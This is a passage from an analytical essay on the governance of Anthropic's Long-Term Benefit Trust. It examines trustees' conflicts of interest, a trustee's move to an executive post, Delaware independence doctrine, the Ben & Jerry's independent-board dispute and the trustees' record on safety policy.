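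Robinson and Bahl would have been more exposed to this problem than Shah. Robinson's organisation, the Centre for Effective Altruism, is close to the centre of the network that employees are expected to fund, and Bahl's, Evidence Action, has long relied on GiveWell. Their departures became public on 21 January 2026, six days before Fortune reported on the founders' pledge. Nobody has said the two events are connected, and the staff pledges were older. Both trustees had left by the time the shares were listed.

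### Who is left

Shah is the only current trustee known to have held a senior post at an effective altruist organisation, and he left GiveWell more than four years ago. Richard Fontaine's think tank has received Open Philanthropy grants for work on AI, which puts him in much the same position as Matheny, though with less money involved. Anthropic's announcements of the appointments of Bernanke and Christopher Stubbs list no post in the movement. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that sitting trustees choose new ones by majority vote. With four in office, Shah would need the votes of two colleagues to appoint someone he knows from the movement.

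The Trust lost expertise in AI safety when trustees with ties to effective altruism left. The movement has paid for much of the world's independent research on AI safety, so many of the people qualified to replace Christiano have worked for it, taken its grants or made friends there. If the trustees avoid everyone with a tie to effective altruism, they will have few safety researchers to choose from. They would do better to ask about a candidate's friendships with Anthropic's executives and who funds the candidate's employer, and to accept some past association with the movement.

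Effective altruists may now have more influence among Anthropic's stockholders than among its trustees. The fund's shares don't vote, thezvi notes, but employees who pledge more shares get more Class E votes. People who believe in giving away most of what they earn have probably pledged more than their colleagues. If the founders and employees can overrule the Trust, those donors would have an unusually large say in whether that happens.

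## What happens when trustees have other roles, or go to work for Anthropic?

On 4 August 2026, Anthropic hired Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the four trustees who elect most of its directors, as its first chief global affairs officer. He left the Trust to take the job and reports to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who also chairs the board that the trustees are supposed to hold accountable. The remaining trustees all have work elsewhere, and one of them, Richard Fontaine, joined a council that advises Anthropic on its government business.

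### From trustee to executive

When Cuéllar joined the Trust on 21 January 2026, he had already announced that he would leave the Carnegie Endowment in July to run the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences and the Knight-Hennessy Scholars programme at Stanford, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*. He was a trustee for about six and a half months, during which the Trust gained its board majority.

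Cuéllar took charge of the Stanford centre in July. Anthropic announced his new job less than four weeks after it announced Bernanke's appointment. Dastin (2026), in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*, reported for Reuters that Cuéllar would work at the company's San Francisco headquarters and manage its relations with the US government and the other countries where it is expanding. He was to step down from both Stanford programmes on 10 August and take leave from the law school, according to Social Science Space's *Cuéllar Leaving Newly Begun Post at CASBS for Global Policy Role* (2026). Abby Smith Rumsey, who chairs the centre's board, said the change "comes as a surprise to all of us".

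By the time of the announcement, he had resigned from the Trust. Anthropic did not say in the announcement when he and the company began discussing the job, whether he stayed out of Trust business during those discussions, or whether his pay includes equity. It also declined to make him available to Reuters for an interview.

Someone already negotiating an executive job seems unlikely to take over a research centre, so the talks may not have become serious until July. But he may have been negotiating when he took over, since he had agreed to run the centre at least six months earlier and it would have been rash to back out for a job that might fall through. Rumsey's surprise is consistent with both explanations, because people rarely tell a new employer that they are talking to another.

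Anthropic pays many of its employees partly in shares, so Cuéllar would normally receive some as an executive. Shares granted in August would have come about three months before the stock market listing. If he pledged any of them to charity, he could receive Class E votes, which might one day count against the Trust he had just left.

The timing of the talks matters because the trustees had a lot to decide that summer. Jay Kreps had left the board on 22 May, so they had to find a new director. In June Anthropic filed confidentially for its share sale. The trustees were presumably entitled to advance notice of this under the arrangement that Morley and colleagues describe. Bilanz reports that the Trust can also block important decisions.

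The company must also have been working out how the Trust's powers would fit with the founders' new share. If HeadTopics is right, the founders gained a say over one of the four directors the Trust elects, a change that probably needed the trustees' agreement. The trustees may have been discussing it with the company while Cuéllar was discussing a job there, or he may have left before the subject came up.

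### How a possible job can sway an overseer

An overseer who hopes to work for a company has a reason to please it, even before anyone makes an offer. Dario Amodei can't end a trustee's term, but he can decide not to hire them, so a trustee who wanted a job at Anthropic would have a reason not to try to replace its directors.

Cuéllar's move may also affect the remaining and future trustees, who now know that serving on the Trust can lead to a senior post at the company. This probably matters little to Bernanke, who is in his seventies and has already held one of the most powerful jobs in the world, but it would matter more to a trustee in mid-career.

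Researchers have measured this effect in other professions. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, studied credit analysts who went to work for companies whose debt they had rated. Using other agencies' ratings as a benchmark, they found that the analysts had given their future employers inflated ratings.

Government lawyers seem to behave differently. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, followed 336 lawyers who worked on accounting cases for the US Securities and Exchange Commission, many of whom could expect offers from private law firms. On average, the results fitted the theory that lawyers with such prospects pursue their cases harder to show off their skill, but there were some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

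The two findings are compatible if overseers try to show their next employer what it wants to see. A law firm wants someone who wins cases, while a company wants a good rating for its debt. A trustee who moves to Anthropic looks more like the credit analyst, because the future employer is the company they oversaw. But Anthropic hired Cuéllar to deal with governments, and a trustee with a reputation for independence would be more useful in that job than one known for doing whatever management wanted. So the prospect of this particular job would not necessarily have made him more lenient.

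### US rules for officials and auditors

Federal law makes it a crime for an executive-branch official to take part in a matter that affects the finances of a company while negotiating a job there. Ethics regulations usually require the official to stop working on matters that affect the company even earlier, after sending it a résumé or answering its approach with anything other than a refusal. Senior officials must also notify their ethics office within three business days of starting negotiations.

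Darleen Druyun's case shows why the law forbids the overlap itself, whether or not a favour can be proved. Druyun, a senior buyer for the US Air Force, negotiated a job at Boeing while she was handling its contracts. She at first denied favouring the company, but later admitted agreeing to a higher price for refuelling aircraft than she thought appropriate, partly as a "parting gift" to Boeing. In 2004 a court sentenced her to nine months in prison. Without her confession, the price might have looked like the result of ordinary bargaining. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar did anyone a favour.

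Auditors, who check companies' accounts, have a cooling-off rule. The energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud, had hired several of its senior staff from its own auditor. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars an accounting firm from auditing a public company whose chief executive or senior finance officers worked on that company's audit for the firm within the previous year. A company that hires its auditor too soon must therefore find a new accounting firm, so everyone involved has a reason to wait. Professional standards also require an auditor who discusses a job with a client to tell the accounting firm and leave the audit at once. A colleague then reviews the auditor's work.

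These rules don't bind the trustees, because they are neither federal officials nor auditors. The trustees owe a duty of loyalty under trust law, but Delaware allows a trust's governing document to narrow that duty, so its extent depends on the Trust Agreement. The table shows how similar rules would have applied to Cuéllar.

| Rule | What it requires | Effect of a similar rule on Cuéllar |
|---|---|---|
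| Federal job-negotiation law | Stepping aside from matters that affect the prospective employer | Almost no Trust business left for him once talks began |
| Auditing standards on job talks | Reporting the talks, stopping work and having a colleague review it | The other trustees re-examine his recent votes |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | A one-year wait before certain senior jobs | No executive post at Anthropic before August 2027 |

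Recusal suits a federal official who handles many companies and can pass one of them to a colleague. The Trust oversees only Anthropic, so a trustee who stepped aside from everything affecting the company would have nothing left to do. Before Bernanke joined in July, a recusal would also have left only Neil Buddy Shah and Fontaine to vote. A simpler rule would require trustees to resign when job talks become serious. They might give up the seat for a job that never came, but they would bear that risk instead of the public. Jason Matheny's resignation in 2023 is something of a precedent.

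The auditors' cooling-off year is harder to copy exactly. It covers only jobs running the company or overseeing its accounts, so it would not stop an auditor from becoming head of government relations. For the Trust, the sensible equivalent would bar trustees from executive posts and board seats, because trustees choose directors, who supervise the executives.

Such a ban would have made Anthropic wait a year for him in 2026, when it needed someone who could talk to Washington. Earlier that year the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic's technology after a standoff over the limits the company sets on military use, and the company was challenging the decision in court. The Trump administration had also temporarily barred it from selling its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreigners.

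The Trust also has trouble filling its seats, and some candidates might object to the restriction. But few would have planned to work for Anthropic, and a ban should discourage those who want to keep that option open. The trustees could probably ask new trustees to promise in writing to wait a year before working for Anthropic, without amending the Trust Agreement.

### The defence of Cuéllar's move

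Cuéllar resigned from the Trust before he started work at Anthropic, so he never drew an executive's salary while he could vote on the company's directors. Anthropic announced his resignation and his new job together. He also thought well of the company before he took the job. When he joined the Trust in January, Anthropic reported him as saying that its leaders had shown "a genuine commitment" to thinking about AI's effects on society. His praise in August was warmer but consistent with that view.

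As with Christiano, the experience that made Cuéllar useful as a trustee also made him worth hiring. A 2025 study he co-led informed SB 53, a California law that protects whistleblowers at AI companies and requires larger developers to report on their standards and on incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed the bill. In little more than a year, Cuéllar went from advising a state on rules for AI companies to overseeing one of them, and then to representing it before governments.

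Anthropic may also benefit from having an executive who has seen the company's duties from a trustee's position. Oren Cass, who founded the conservative think tank American Compass and calls Cuéllar a friend, told Reuters that Cuéllar would be "open-minded" to the administration's positions. Cuéllar might be equally willing to tell his new colleagues when a regulator makes a valid argument.

He resigned before starting the job, so he was never an executive with a vote on the Trust. But he may have been both a trustee and a candidate for the job for weeks or months, and his resignation doesn't resolve that conflict. The announcement could have settled the matter by giving the date he stopped taking part in Trust business.

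His resignation also creates a confidentiality problem. Trustees have to speak frankly to each other about directors and management, including Daniela Amodei, and Cuéllar now works for her. Even if he keeps those conversations private, the remaining trustees may be less frank with each other if they think one of them could soon be an Anthropic executive.

### Fontaine's seat on the advisory council

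On 27 August 2025, less than three months after Fontaine became a trustee, Anthropic (2025) named him as one of the 11 initial members of its National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council. The members help the company find uses for its models that strengthen the United States and its close allies, in fields such as cybersecurity and intelligence analysis. They also help it deepen its partnerships with government and develop industry standards. Anthropic disclosed the overlap by identifying Fontaine as a trustee in the list of members, but it did not state whether it pays them.

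In the same announcement, Anthropic listed its recent work for the government, including a $200 million agreement with the Department of Defense to develop prototypes. A few months later the Pentagon blacklisted the company. If Anthropic's directors had to decide whether to hold to its limits on military use or compromise, the trustees would have to judge their decision. Fontaine would be judging a relationship he had agreed to help build. He might be reluctant to see it fail, or he might have gone into it with firm views about what the military should not do with AI.

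The defence is that the council advises the company but does not manage it. It can recommend a project, but executives decide whether to pursue it. Trustees already advise the company, as Anthropic noted when it announced Fontaine's appointment, so on this view the council seat only gives him another way to do so.

As a trustee, however, Fontaine has to consider everyone Anthropic's conduct affects, while on the council he helps the company serve one group of customers. The other trustees decide whether he keeps his Trust seat, but Anthropic created the council and picked its members, so he could lose his council seat by annoying the company's executives. Losing an advisory role might not trouble him much, but the company can offer such roles to trustees whenever it likes.

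Expertise does not justify the overlap very well either. The Trust needs a trustee who knows national security, but the council did not need Fontaine in particular. Its other ten members included a former deputy director of the CIA, a former acting secretary of defense and two former heads of the agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons. Anthropic would have lost little by leaving him off the council, since he could still have met its members and told the other trustees what he learned.

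Nasdaq's independence test for company directors offers one way to judge how much a payment would matter. A director doesn't count as independent if the company has paid them more than $120,000 in any 12-month period within the past three years, apart from fees for serving on the board. The test does not cover trustees, but if Anthropic does pay Fontaine for his advice, publishing the amount would let outsiders apply the same limit to him.

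### Who pays for Fontaine's think tank

Fontaine's main employer is the Center for a New American Security, a think tank that depends on donors. It publishes their names, grouped by the size of their gifts, so outsiders can check for conflicts. He is also executive director of the Trilateral Commission, a forum for political and business leaders from North America, Europe and Asia.

A gift from Anthropic would be the most direct conflict, because the company would be helping to fund the employer of someone who elects its directors. A gift from Amazon or Google would be harder to interpret, because both have invested in Anthropic but also have many other reasons to support a Washington think tank. A gift from OpenAI might bias Fontaine against Anthropic, and a trustee should not be beholden to the company's main rival. Microsoft has invested in both companies, so it would be difficult to say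 which one its money might lead him to favor.

The size of a gift matters more than whether a company appears on the list. A think tank with a hundred donors can manage without one that gives $25,000, but it might have to lay off researchers if it lost one that gave a tenth of its budget. The list also doesn't show what a donor hopes to receive in future, or what Fontaine's staff hope to raise. His researchers write about subjects Anthropic has taken a position on, such as restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. If they agree with the company, readers may wonder whether his Trust seat influenced them, even if they reached their view long before he joined.

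The think tank could address much of this by refusing money from Anthropic while Fontaine is a trustee and disclosing his seat whenever it publishes research that affects the company. Neither step would restrict what its researchers write.

### The other trustees' employers

Anthropic markets Claude to healthcare organisations, nonprofits and governments, so Shah's Clinton Health Access Initiative and the health ministries it works with are the sort of customers the company wants. A conflict could arise if Anthropic gave the charity cheap access to its models or worked with it on a project for a health ministry. Such a project might do a lot of good, but it would also make Shah's success in his main job depend partly on the company whose directors he helps to choose.

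Nasdaq also has a rule for this situation, though again only for directors. A director who is an executive of a charity does not count as independent if the company's payments to the charity in a year exceed $200,000 or 5% of the charity's revenue, whichever is more. For a charity with revenue of $200 million, the limit would be $10 million. A project well below that limit could still matter a great deal to the charity's reputation, so for trustees it would be better to disclose arrangements of any size.

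US securities rules also require a listed company to disclose transactions above $120,000 in which a director, an executive or a large holder of its voting stock has a material interest. Trustees are not directors or executives, but together they control the only Class T share, so lawyers could argue that the rule covers them. If it does, a large payment to Shah's charity could fall under the rule, depending on whether his job there gives him a material interest in the payment.

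Anthropic says Bernanke is a distinguished fellow at the Brookings Institution. Like Fontaine's think tank, Brookings accepts donations from companies. In 2015 he also became an adviser to the hedge fund company Citadel and the bond fund manager Pimco. If he still advises either firm, he would have to be careful about what he tells it as well as how he votes. Trustees can learn of major plans before the public does, and investment firms could profit from that information now that Anthropic's shares trade on the stock market. Insider trading law already forbids him to pass it on for that purpose.

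Stubbs is a member of JASON, which Kahn mentions among his qualifications. His membership could become a conflict if the government asked the group to assess AI systems such as Claude, because he would be judging a product of the company he helps to oversee. Anthropic has also committed $150 million over three years to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI, and many of the scientists who might benefit are his colleagues. Recusal would work better for Stubbs than it would have for Cuéllar, because Stubbs could sit out a single JASON study and still do all his work as a trustee.

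## Does having no financial stake make the trustees independent?

When Bernanke joined the Trust in July 2026, Anthropic called the trustees independent of its management and investors on the grounds that they hold no equity, don't share in the company's profits, and "are compensated only for their time and service". It used these three facts about money to support a claim about the trustees' judgement.

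Anthropic used to treat financial disinterest and independence as separate matters. In 2023, Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* listed two aims, to "insulate the Trustees from financial interest" and to give them enough independence to weigh the public's interests against stockholders'. The prospectus also mentions both. A trustee could easily have no financial stake in Anthropic and still not be independent.

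### What the trustees are paid

Anthropic pays the trustees or arranges their pay, but its announcements don't give the amount or identify who sets it. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and a Reuters report in The Standard describe the prospectus but give no figure either. The terms are most likely in the Trust Agreement, which Anthropic filed with the prospectus.

Directors of large American companies typically receive more than $300,000 a year, over half of it in stock. If trustees received a similar sum in cash, it would probably matter little to Bernanke, but it could be a large part of the income of a professor or the head of a charity. Such a trustee might hesitate to do anything that put the seat at risk.

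Who can change the fee matters at least as much. If executives could raise or cut it each year, they would have a small but regular influence over the trustees who oversee them. They would have much less if the fee were fixed in an agreement that couldn't be amended without the trustees' consent. Trustees who set their own pay from the company's money would have a conflict of interest, which is why Delaware's courts closely scrutinize the pay that directors award themselves.

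The ban on equity is also less clear-cut now that the shares trade publicly. A trustee who owns a broad index fund will own a small part of Anthropic as soon as the fund buys its shares, and one who owns shares in Amazon or Google already has an indirect interest. The sums are small. Someone with $2 million in a fund that had put 1% of its money into Anthropic would hold $20,000 of the company, and would lose $2,000 if its price fell 10%. US ethics rules let federal officials keep diversified funds for much the same reason.

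### Disinterest and independence in Delaware law

Delaware courts ask whether a director is interested in a decision and whether they are independent when deciding whether to trust their judgement. A director is interested if they stand to gain or lose personally from the decision. A director lacks independence if they are so close to an interested person, or so indebted to one, that they might not decide on the merits. Someone who owns no shares and gains nothing from a decision can therefore still lack independence.

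That happened in a 2003 case about Oracle, the software company. Stockholders had accused its chief executive, Larry Ellison, and three other directors of selling shares on inside information. Oracle's board gave the matter to a committee of two new directors, both Stanford professors, who recommended dropping the case. Neither had sold any of those shares, and both had tenure, so nobody could easily punish them for their decision.

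The judge, Leo Strine, looked instead at the committee members' ties to Stanford, where both were professors. One of the accused directors also taught there and had once taught one of the two members. Another was an alumnus whose family foundation had given Stanford millions of dollars. Ellison had given money too, and had discussed giving much more. Strine didn't accuse the professors of bad faith, but he ruled that they had failed to prove their independence, because people care about colleagues and institutions as well as income. "Homo sapiens is not merely homo economicus," he wrote. Ellison and his chief financial officer later won the case, so the committee may well have been right to want it dropped, but its members weren't the right people to decide that.

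*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. A stockholder wanted to sue the company's leaders on its behalf, and the court had to determine whether enough directors could decide impartially if the company should sue. One director, W. J. Rankin, had retired from the company and had once voted against the chief executive, Paul Kruse, on a question of board leadership. Delaware's Supreme Court still doubted his independence, because he owed his career to the Kruse family, which had also helped raise money for a college building that bears his name. The judges thought that voting against Kruse on board leadership was very different from deciding to sue him.

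Under Delaware law, moving in the same social circles as someone does not by itself disqualify a director as independent of that person. In 2004 the state's Supreme Court rejected a challenge to directors of Martha Stewart's company that rested on their friendship with her.

In March 2025 Delaware's legislature made it harder to challenge directors in court, after several companies had moved to other states or threatened to. If the board of a listed company has found that a director meets the stock exchange's independence rules, courts must now presume that the director is disinterested unless a challenger presents "substantial and particularized facts" to the contrary. Exchange rules deal mostly with payments, jobs and family, so the new law brings Delaware closer to Anthropic's approach, which gives a lot of weight to financial tests. But the law also considers personal ties. To be disinterested,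 a director must have no material interest in a transaction and no material relationship with anyone who has one. Anthropic's phrase "financially disinterested" covers only part of this definition.

These cases don't bind the trustees, who are not directors. The Delaware tests also apply to particular decisions, such as whether to sue a named person, and in *Oracle* the committee had the burden of proving its independence, which directors usually don't. The cases are still useful because they show what experienced judges think can sway decent people with no money at stake. By the reasoning in *Oracle*, the head of a charity or think tank has a weaker claim to independence than a tenured professor, because raising money for the institution is part of the job. A court that worried about a tie to a former teacher would probably also have worried about Paul Christiano, who once shared a house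 with Dario Amodei.

### What a ban on shares leaves open

The ban on equity frees trustees from the strongest financial pressure on most directors, the share price. Trustees are still exposed to pressure through their other work. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* records that Matheny stepped down to pre-empt conflicts with RAND's policy work, so at least one trustee thought a tie through his employer was reason enough to leave. Cuéllar's move to an executive post showed that a trustee who holds no equity now can still acquire it later.

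Shared belief is harder to police than a financial stake, and it may matter more. According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's founders hold that safety and commercial success "go hand in hand". A trustee who agrees has no shares to protect but still has a reason to want revenue, because they believe it pays for safety. Such a trustee could approve one launch after another with a clear conscience. That belief may be correct, so it is hard to call this a bias. But it lets a trustee treat concern for safety as a reason for growth, and no rule about shareholdings can prevent that.

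Trustees also depend on the company for most of their information. The second and better-known ruling in *Marchand* addressed this problem. According to the complaint, Blue Bell's managers had received repeated reports of listeria in its plants, yet the board's minutes showed no regular discussion of food safety. The court held that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a way for the board to hear about the risks most central to the business. Even a director with no ties to Blue Bell could not have acted on the reports, because the managers didn't pass them on to the board.

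Anthropic's trustees are formally in a better position, because they have been promised quarterly reports on the company's safety commitments and have a right to ask for more. But company employees write those reports, and they choose which tests to run and how to describe ambiguous results. Trustees also can't ask for a document unless they know it exists.

thezvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside the company, even if its rivals don't. These could give the trustees a second source, provided the testers could speak to them without an executive in the room and the trustees could read their findings unedited. Of all the changes that would make the trustees more independent, this is probably the most useful, and it has nothing to do with who owns shares.

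Trustees also face pressure from inside the Trust, because their colleagues decide whether to renew their terms. A trustee who wants to keep the seat, and any fee that comes with it, has a reason to avoid being the one who always objects.

### The trouble with having nothing at stake

Trustees could be too close to Anthropic, but some legal scholars and economists worry instead that people with no financial stake have no particular reason to do the work well.

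Companies pay directors in stock to motivate them. Sanjai Bhagat, Dennis Carey and Charles Elson (1999), in *Director Ownership, Corporate Performance, and Management Turnover*, found that the more stock the independent directors of a poorly performing company owned, the more likely the company was to replace its chief executive. This is only a correlation, but the obvious explanation is that removing a chief executive is unpleasant, and a director who is losing money has a motive to go through with it. Trustees might someday need to force the same decision for the sake of safety, and they would have no financial loss to prompt them.

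Nobody has a good way to pay for safety instead. A bonus for every year without a disaster would reward luck, and one for passing tests would encourage easy tests. Fried and Reiter (2026) argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* that benefiting society is too open-ended a goal for a company to reward. They call bodies like the Trust "self-appointed mission guardians" and describe them as "agents without principals", meaning people who act on behalf of others who cannot instruct or dismiss them.

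According to Fried and Reiter, most critics expect such guardians to do too little, giving way bit by bit because the company needs investors' money, strategic partners and founders who want to stay, and because its employees hold shares. Fried and Reiter accept that this could happen, but argue that guardians can also do too much. Because they answer to nobody and gain nothing from success, guardians might hurt investors and damage their own cause in the process. Fried and Reiter call this combination "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the ice cream company.

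### Ben & Jerry's independent board

In 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, a Vermont company known for progressive politics. To close the deal, Unilever agreed to give the subsidiary an unusual board. Nine of its 11 seats belonged to independent directors, who elected one another and could be removed only by a majority of the group. Unilever appointed the subsidiary's chief executive and ran its finances and operations. The independent directors were to protect the brand's integrity and its "social mission", and could block uses of the trademark that they reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand.

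For about twenty years the two sides kept their quarrels private. The board says it objected in 2008 to a plan to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and that Unilever backed down. The factory stayed open, and the directors had apparently stood up to a very large owner though they had no financial reason to.

The arrangement broke down in July 2021. The board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal since 2018, decided to end sales in what the company called the Occupied Palestinian Territory. Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who had made and sold its ice cream in Israel since the late 1980s. Unilever objected to the decision. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a line to the announcement promising to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board had not wanted that line and sent NBC its own statement.

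Several American states sold their Unilever securities, an activist investor became involved, and the directors and Unilever went to court. In 2022 Unilever gave Zinger everything he needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories it controls. This left the directors with no way to stop any of those sales, including the ones they had objected to. Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025.

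Fried and Reiter count this as double trouble, because the guardians harmed investors and got the opposite of what they wanted. They say Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. Some of that loss probably had other causes, since Unilever's shares also fell in January 2022 when investors disliked its bid for drug company GSK's consumer health business. Fried and Reiter also argue that the boycott lay outside the company's historic mission, which listed 11 priorities such as sustainable farming and support for nonprofits. The directors claimed the boycott was within their responsibilities, and the merger agreement did allow the objectives to evolve. Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

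### How far does the comparison hold?

The two bodies share a basic design but differ in almost everything else. In both, people with no share in the profits choose their own successors and can overrule those who have one.

| | Ben & Jerry's independent directors | Anthropic's trustees |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | Nine of 11 on the subsidiary's board | Up to five, none on the company's board |
| Direct power | Blocking certain uses of the brand | Electing and removing directors |
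| How they can lose the seat | By a majority of the independent directors | By non-renewal after one year |
| Owners' way out | None in the agreement | Override by a supermajority of stockholders |
| Stated mission | 11 listed priorities | Advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity" |

Mittal's board could announce a boycott by itself, but Anthropic's trustees can act only through the directors, which gives someone a chance to object or talk them out of it.

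Fried and Reiter found a further limit in the charter that applied before the listing. For some matters, the board could need approval from either a director elected by certain preferred stockholders or 61% of all directors. Four of seven directors is 57%, so the Trust's directors would have needed a fifth vote. Since the listing, the founders have controlled the other three seats.

These checks make a rupture like the one at Ben & Jerry's less likely, and the override gives stockholders a way to end one. Fried and Reiter think the override may be why Anthropic has avoided a crisis so far, though it also makes trustees more likely to do too little. They predict that few companies will choose guardians whom investors cannot remove.

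The risk is greater at Anthropic in one respect, because its mission is so broad that a trustee could connect almost any cause to it, from labour policy to relations with China, and nobody could easily show that the trustee had strayed. Critics of the boycott, by contrast, could point out that it wasn't on a list of 11 priorities. Three years of calm don't prove much either. Ben & Jerry's first independent directors had come from its old public board and worked quietly with Unilever for years. The directors who fought Unilever in 2021 were colleagues and successors whom nobody at Unilever had chosen.

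Fried and Reiter's other example is OpenAI's failed dismissal of Sam Altman. The directors seem to have acted at least partly because they thought the mission required it. Several of OpenAI's most safety-minded researchers later left to start competitors. Soon after the dismissal, TheWrap asked Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic as it designed the Trust, whether we could see the same thing at Anthropic. She answered, "Yes, I think we could," though she thought the company had aimed for stability.

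Fried and Reiter acknowledge that two failures are a small sample, and counting OpenAI as one of them is debatable. If Altman's dismissal had succeeded, people might now cite it as proof that guardians work. Their argument about competition is stronger. If one company holds back a profitable product for its mission, "unguarded" rivals will take the business, so guardians at one or two companies protect society only a little. This gives Anthropic's trustees a respectable reason to use their power sparingly, but it also makes it hard to tell when they are holding back only out of timidity.

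Ben & Jerry's is an oddly encouraging example of independence. Its directors had no share in Unilever's profits, chose their own colleagues and took Unilever, the company's owner, to court. People in that position can evidently stand up to a corporation. But the directors lacked a reason to weigh the likely consequences, perhaps partly because they had no financial stake. They also had outside commitments. Mittal was a trustee of the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which supported the Oakland Institute, a nonprofit she ran that was active on the same conflict. A watchdog complained to the tax authorities about one payment of $104,000.

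### What the trustees have done

Most of what outsiders know about how the trustees work comes from a Financial Times account published in September 2026, when the Trust had three members. The newspaper reported that the trustees met weekly, were often in contact with the company's leaders, and supported a limited release of Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models.

The trustees meet weekly, which is a lot of work for people with other jobs. The board of a large company typically meets about eight times a year, so the trustees may be better informed than many directors, and it seems unfair to call them figureheads. If they met less often, they could hardly keep up with a company that changes so fast. But people who talk to executives every week for years also come to like them, or at least to see problems the way the executives do.

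The Mythos release is the best evidence that the trustees' views affect real decisions. Limiting who could use a powerful model presumably cost Anthropic some revenue, at least for a time, and the trustees backed the limit. But they may have simply agreed to management's proposal, or they may have pressed for the limit privately, so their support doesn't show how much influence they had. Testing their independence would require a case in which they wanted more caution than the chief executive did.

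Anthropic's decision to loosen its safety policy in February 2026 could have been such a case. The Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. Fried and Reiter quote the Wall Street Journal's report that Anthropic had previously paused work on a model that could be classed as dangerous, but would now stop doing so if a competitor released a comparable or better one. They attribute the change to competition.

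Under the previous version of the policy, the chief executive and the company's responsible scaling officer proposed changes, and the board approved them "in consultation with" the Trust. The trustees therefore had to be consulted but could not vote on the changes. The trustees at the time were Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar, and Cuéllar had joined only a month before. The Trust did not get its board majority until seven weeks later. No objection from any of the three has become public.

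The trustees' silence has several possible explanations. They may have agreed that a pause by one company achieves little when others carry on, which is Fried and Reiter's view of guardians at a single firm. They may have argued for tighter wording and won some of it. Or they may have objected, lost and kept quiet, because resigning in protest would have left even fewer people on the Trust. Whatever the reason, the company dropped one of its best-known safety commitments, and the body it had created for "extreme events" did not visibly resist. Once it had its majority, the Trust could have chosen directors who wanted the commitment back, but no public evidence suggests that it tried.

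The trustees' choice of directors may also count against their independence, if Fried and Reiter are right about one disputed seat. They list Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, among the four directors the Trust had appointed as of April 2026, and put Liddell in a seat elected by common stockholders. loops inferred the reverse from the September charter. On Fried and Reiter's reading, the Trust-appointed majority that Anthropic announced in April included the company's own president, and without her the Trust would have appointed three of the seven directors. A trustee could defend the choice by saying that she knows the company and shares its mission.

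The trustees are not publicly known to have overruled Anthropic's management, whether by removing a director, electing one over the company's objection or publicly criticising a decision. Fried and Reiter's evidence for the 2008 dispute over Ben & Jerry's Waterbury factory is a complaint that the Ben & Jerry's board filed in court 14 years later. Anthropic's trustees may have won similar arguments, but the public may never learn of them unless a lawsuit or a trustee's memoir reveals them.
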